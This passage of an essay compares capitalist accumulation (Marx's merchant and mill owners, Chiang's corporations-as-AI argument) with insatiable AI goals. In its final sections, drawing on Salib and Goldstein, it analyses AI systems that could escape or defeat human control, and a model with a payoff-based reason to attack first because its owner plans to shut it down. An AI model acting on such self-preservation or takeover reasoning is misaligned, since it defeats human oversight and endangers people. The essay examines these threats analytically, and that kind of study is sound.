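| Each always wants more | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Rivalry doesn't change the total in the bottom row, because a village that always wants more takes the whole forest even when it is alone. A rival reduces that village's share from 100 hectares to 50. Bostrom's strongest claim was about such an agent without rivals, so competition cannot explain the behaviour he predicted. A court that only protects property doesn't help here. It would have to limit how much each village may take, as the rules at Törbel and Ostrom's other lasting commons did.

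### Marx on capital without limit

Karl Marx gave two explanations of why owners of capital never have enough, one based on their aim and the other on their competitors. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he compared two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes. He is finished once he has the clothes, and his wants limit how often he does this. A merchant buys cotton for £100 to sell it for £110. He begins and ends with money, and £110 is as limited a sum as £100, so he has the same reason to increase it again. Marx concluded that "the circulation of capital has therefore no limits".

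Marx credited the distinction to Aristotle, who had separated running a household from making money. A household needs only so much grain and oil, but someone who pursues wealth as an end in itself has no stopping point. In the terms used for artificial agents, only the household's goal is satiable.

This explains why the merchant continues once he has the aim, but not why he has it. Marx answered that later in the book. He thought a miser's passion for wealth was a personal quirk, whereas a capitalist's was the effect of a "social mechanism, of which he is but one of the wheels". In Marx's account, competition imposes the laws of capitalist production on each owner from outside and forces him to keep extending his capital "in order to preserve it".

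For example, suppose two mill owners make cloth for 10 pence a yard and sell it for 12. One is content with his income and spends it. The other invests his profits in a larger mill that makes cloth for 8 pence, and cuts his price to 9. The contented owner now loses a penny on every yard if he matches the price, and loses his customers if he doesn't. To keep the income he was content with, he has to build a larger mill too.

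Unlike in the case of the villages, the law protects both men's property throughout. Nobody seizes the first owner's looms, but they lose their value because the law does not guarantee him any customers. Many medieval guilds came closer to guaranteeing customers by limiting how many looms or apprentices a master could keep.

Competition is the better of Marx's explanations, partly because of his own evidence. He quoted a Dr Aikin, who wrote in 1795 that Manchester's early manufacturers had lived like misers. In the early eighteenth century, a manufacturer who served his guests a pint of foreign wine could expect his neighbours to disapprove. By the end of the century manufacturers spent freely, and Marx thought they were torn between accumulating and enjoying themselves. People with such divided wants might stop accumulating if competition did not force them to continue. A village baker with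 loyal customers often runs one shop for forty years, so competitive pressure is stronger in some trades than in others.

Marx wrote that production expands in very different kinds of society, not only capitalist ones, and cited peasants in India who owned their tools and worked their land without a capitalist. But he argued that under capitalism, an owner who stops growing may not survive. States can be in the same position. The Soviet Union, for example, still had military rivals after it abolished private capital.

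Horkheimer and Adorno replaced "capitalism" with vaguer words in their book and put much of the blame on instrumental reason. In *Alienation and Autonomy*, an Emory University dissertation, Walsh (2024) argues that the critique of instrumental reason led them and Habermas to misunderstand how capitalism works and how to judge it. He also blames that critique for two faults critics often find in the Frankfurt School, its focus on Europe and its drift towards moral theory without an account of society. He wants critical theorists to abandon the critique and rethink ideas such as alienation and autonomy.

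The peasant and the mill owner give some support to Walsh's view. Both reason from ends to means, but the peasant stops when he has his clothes, so means-end reasoning cannot explain why the mill owner continues. The difference is what happens to the mill owner if he stops. Still, abandoning the critique altogether seems to go too far. Soviet planners who expected the Aral Sea to shrink and valued the cotton more than the fish were not defending a market share, and the idea of reasoning about means without ever examining ends describes them rather well.

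### Companies as a model for dangerous machines

Several writers have compared companies with the machines that AI risk theorists fear. The best known is the American science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He discussed the businessman Elon Musk's example of an AI with the harmless-sounding task of picking strawberries. The AI keeps redesigning itself and might end up covering the planet in strawberry fields. New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) reprints the example. Chiang thought that Musk and his peers were describing "unchecked capitalism, disguised as a superintelligent AI". The blog timboucher.ca quotes this line and connects it with the novelist Charles Stross's description of corporations as slow-motion AIs.

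Chiang wanted companies to reconsider their priorities, not to abolish capitalism. In a passage that MetaFilter's *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017) quotes, he asked them to "wake up" and see that a larger market share does not justify ignoring everything else. If Marx is right, this would achieve little. If only the contented mill owner wakes up, he loses his customers to the less thoughtful owner and goes out of business. Chiang's remedy would work for firms that can change their priorities and stay in business, but the others would need a rule that also binds their competitors.

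Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) objects to a different part of the essay. Chiang suggested that billionaires expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because they had behaved that way themselves. The post compares this to arguing that fusion power plants resemble stars, so stars are the real fusion plants and nobody will ever build one. Chiang may be right about why the fear appeals to rich men in California, but that has no bearing on whether the danger is real. If anything, Chiang's comparison supports the fear, since it shows that an organisation with a narrow goal can do damage even when decent people work for it.

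Chiang later said in an interview that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it (University of Notre Dame, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*). This claim is easier to defend because it concerns the present owners of machines and does not predict what the machines will do by themselves.

The mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, connects AI directly with the Frankfurt School. He begins with the Sirens' song and Horkheimer and Adorno's remark that thought becomes an automatic process which a machine can finally replace. His subject is a proof about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September 2026. Some ten thousand software agents produced the 166-page proof in 88 hours, and Gamburd knew of nobody who had read it in full. He expects later proofs to be impossible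 for anyone to read, because the program that checks them rewards correctness whether or not people can follow the argument. Horkheimer and Adorno had also worried about reasoning that produces results without understanding.

Gamburd also describes published mathematics as a commons that AI companies are enclosing. He fears that mathematicians will hide their work, as Tartaglia did in the sixteenth century when he shared his solution of the cubic equation only under an oath of secrecy. This resembles the race between the villages, since a mathematician who would happily publish has to keep secrets if others can use her results to overtake her. The word "enclosing" is a little misleading, because anyone can still read a theorem after a company has trained a model on it, but the mathematician could lose the credit for the next one.

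### Whose goal it is, whether it can be met, and who can stop it

Capital has no mind, so any goal it serves belongs to people. Marx called the capitalist "capital personified", but actual owners also want other things, such as food and a good reputation. An AI system's goal also comes from people at first, and Fourie points out that they may impose different ends on different layers of one system. A developer may train a model to be helpful, a company may sell it to raise revenue, and a shop may use it to get lower prices from suppliers. If the model then haggles ruthlessly, it is pursuing the shop's goal. But training can also produce goals that nobody intended. Such a goal would belong to the machine alone, and no owner's other wants would counterbalance it.

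The aim of increasing capital can never be met, because any sum of money could be larger. A machine may have a goal that can be met, if its designers choose one, which makes machines look safer than capital. Whether designers would choose such a goal depends partly on competition. If one company sells a trading program that stops at a million pounds of profit and another sells one that doesn't stop, most investors will buy the second. The market could therefore make insatiable machines widespread even if satiable ones were just as easy to build.

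The biggest difference is who can stop them. A company acts only through people, who can strike, resign or talk to the police, though it can often replace those who refuse. It also depends on law for its contracts, property and existence. The East India Company governed much of India with its own army, yet Parliament ended its rule by statute in 1858. Parliament acted only after a major rebellion, and far too late for many Indians, but it could act because the company owed its existence to British law.

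A far more capable machine might not depend on anyone in this way. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) divides AI systems into three groups by power. People can reliably control the weakest, whatever goals those systems have. The strongest could reliably defeat humanity and might need nothing from it. A wide range of systems in between have some chance of escaping human control but a real risk of losing a fight. Even a system less intelligent than a person can copy itself instantly and work all day and night, which no company's staff can do. The comparison with companies therefore fits the weak systems and some of the middle group fairly well, but it fits the strongest poorly.

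### Trade as a way out of the race

Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue is meant for the middle group. At present a company owns its AI, and it will shut down a model whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent to replace it with one that manages 80 per cent, which is worth much more. A model that foresees this has a reason to attack first. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3,000 from peace, 1,000 from mutual attack and 5,000 from attacking a peaceful opponent. Like the example of the villages, this assumes that attacking is no harder than defending.

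Punishment would not deter an AI that already expects its owner to destroy it. A right not to be switched off might help, but Salib and Goldstein find such a right fragile. If people kept exploiting the AI but had to treat it better, its gains would come out of their share. The AI would need a payoff of more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to rebelling, and people would need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Both conditions can be met if the total payoff is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999.

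Trade can avoid this problem because it adds to what there is to divide. A treaty in which each side promised never to attack would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But a court could enforce a small bargain, in which an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each bargain brings each side 3, after 1,667 bargains each has more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could start to deter it.

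The calculation treats distant bargains as worth as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more bargains were needed, but this is wrong if the discount rate is constant. If each bargain counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is better. Trade is better only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per bargain. That allows a discount of about 20 per cent a year if the two sides trade daily, but only about 0.7 per cent if they trade monthly. A small chance at each step that the other side will attack has a similar effect, so the suspicion that starts the race between the villages can also undo the benefits of trade.

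Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. The evidence is encouraging but mixed, since the European powers traded heavily with one another and still went to war in 1914. It also concerns people who could all expect to need one another later.

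Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if an AI stopped needing people. They expect human work to stay useful for a long time because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can earn £1,000 an hour by designing drugs and also folds laundry faster than any person. It should still pay someone £20 an hour for the laundry and spend its own time on drugs. This works while the AI's time is scarce. If it can run another copy of itself for £5 an hour, the copy will fold the laundry, and the person will have to accept less than £5 or find other work.

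Even if trade succeeded, AIs that always want more could keep every contract and still compete as the mill owners did, each expanding because the others were.
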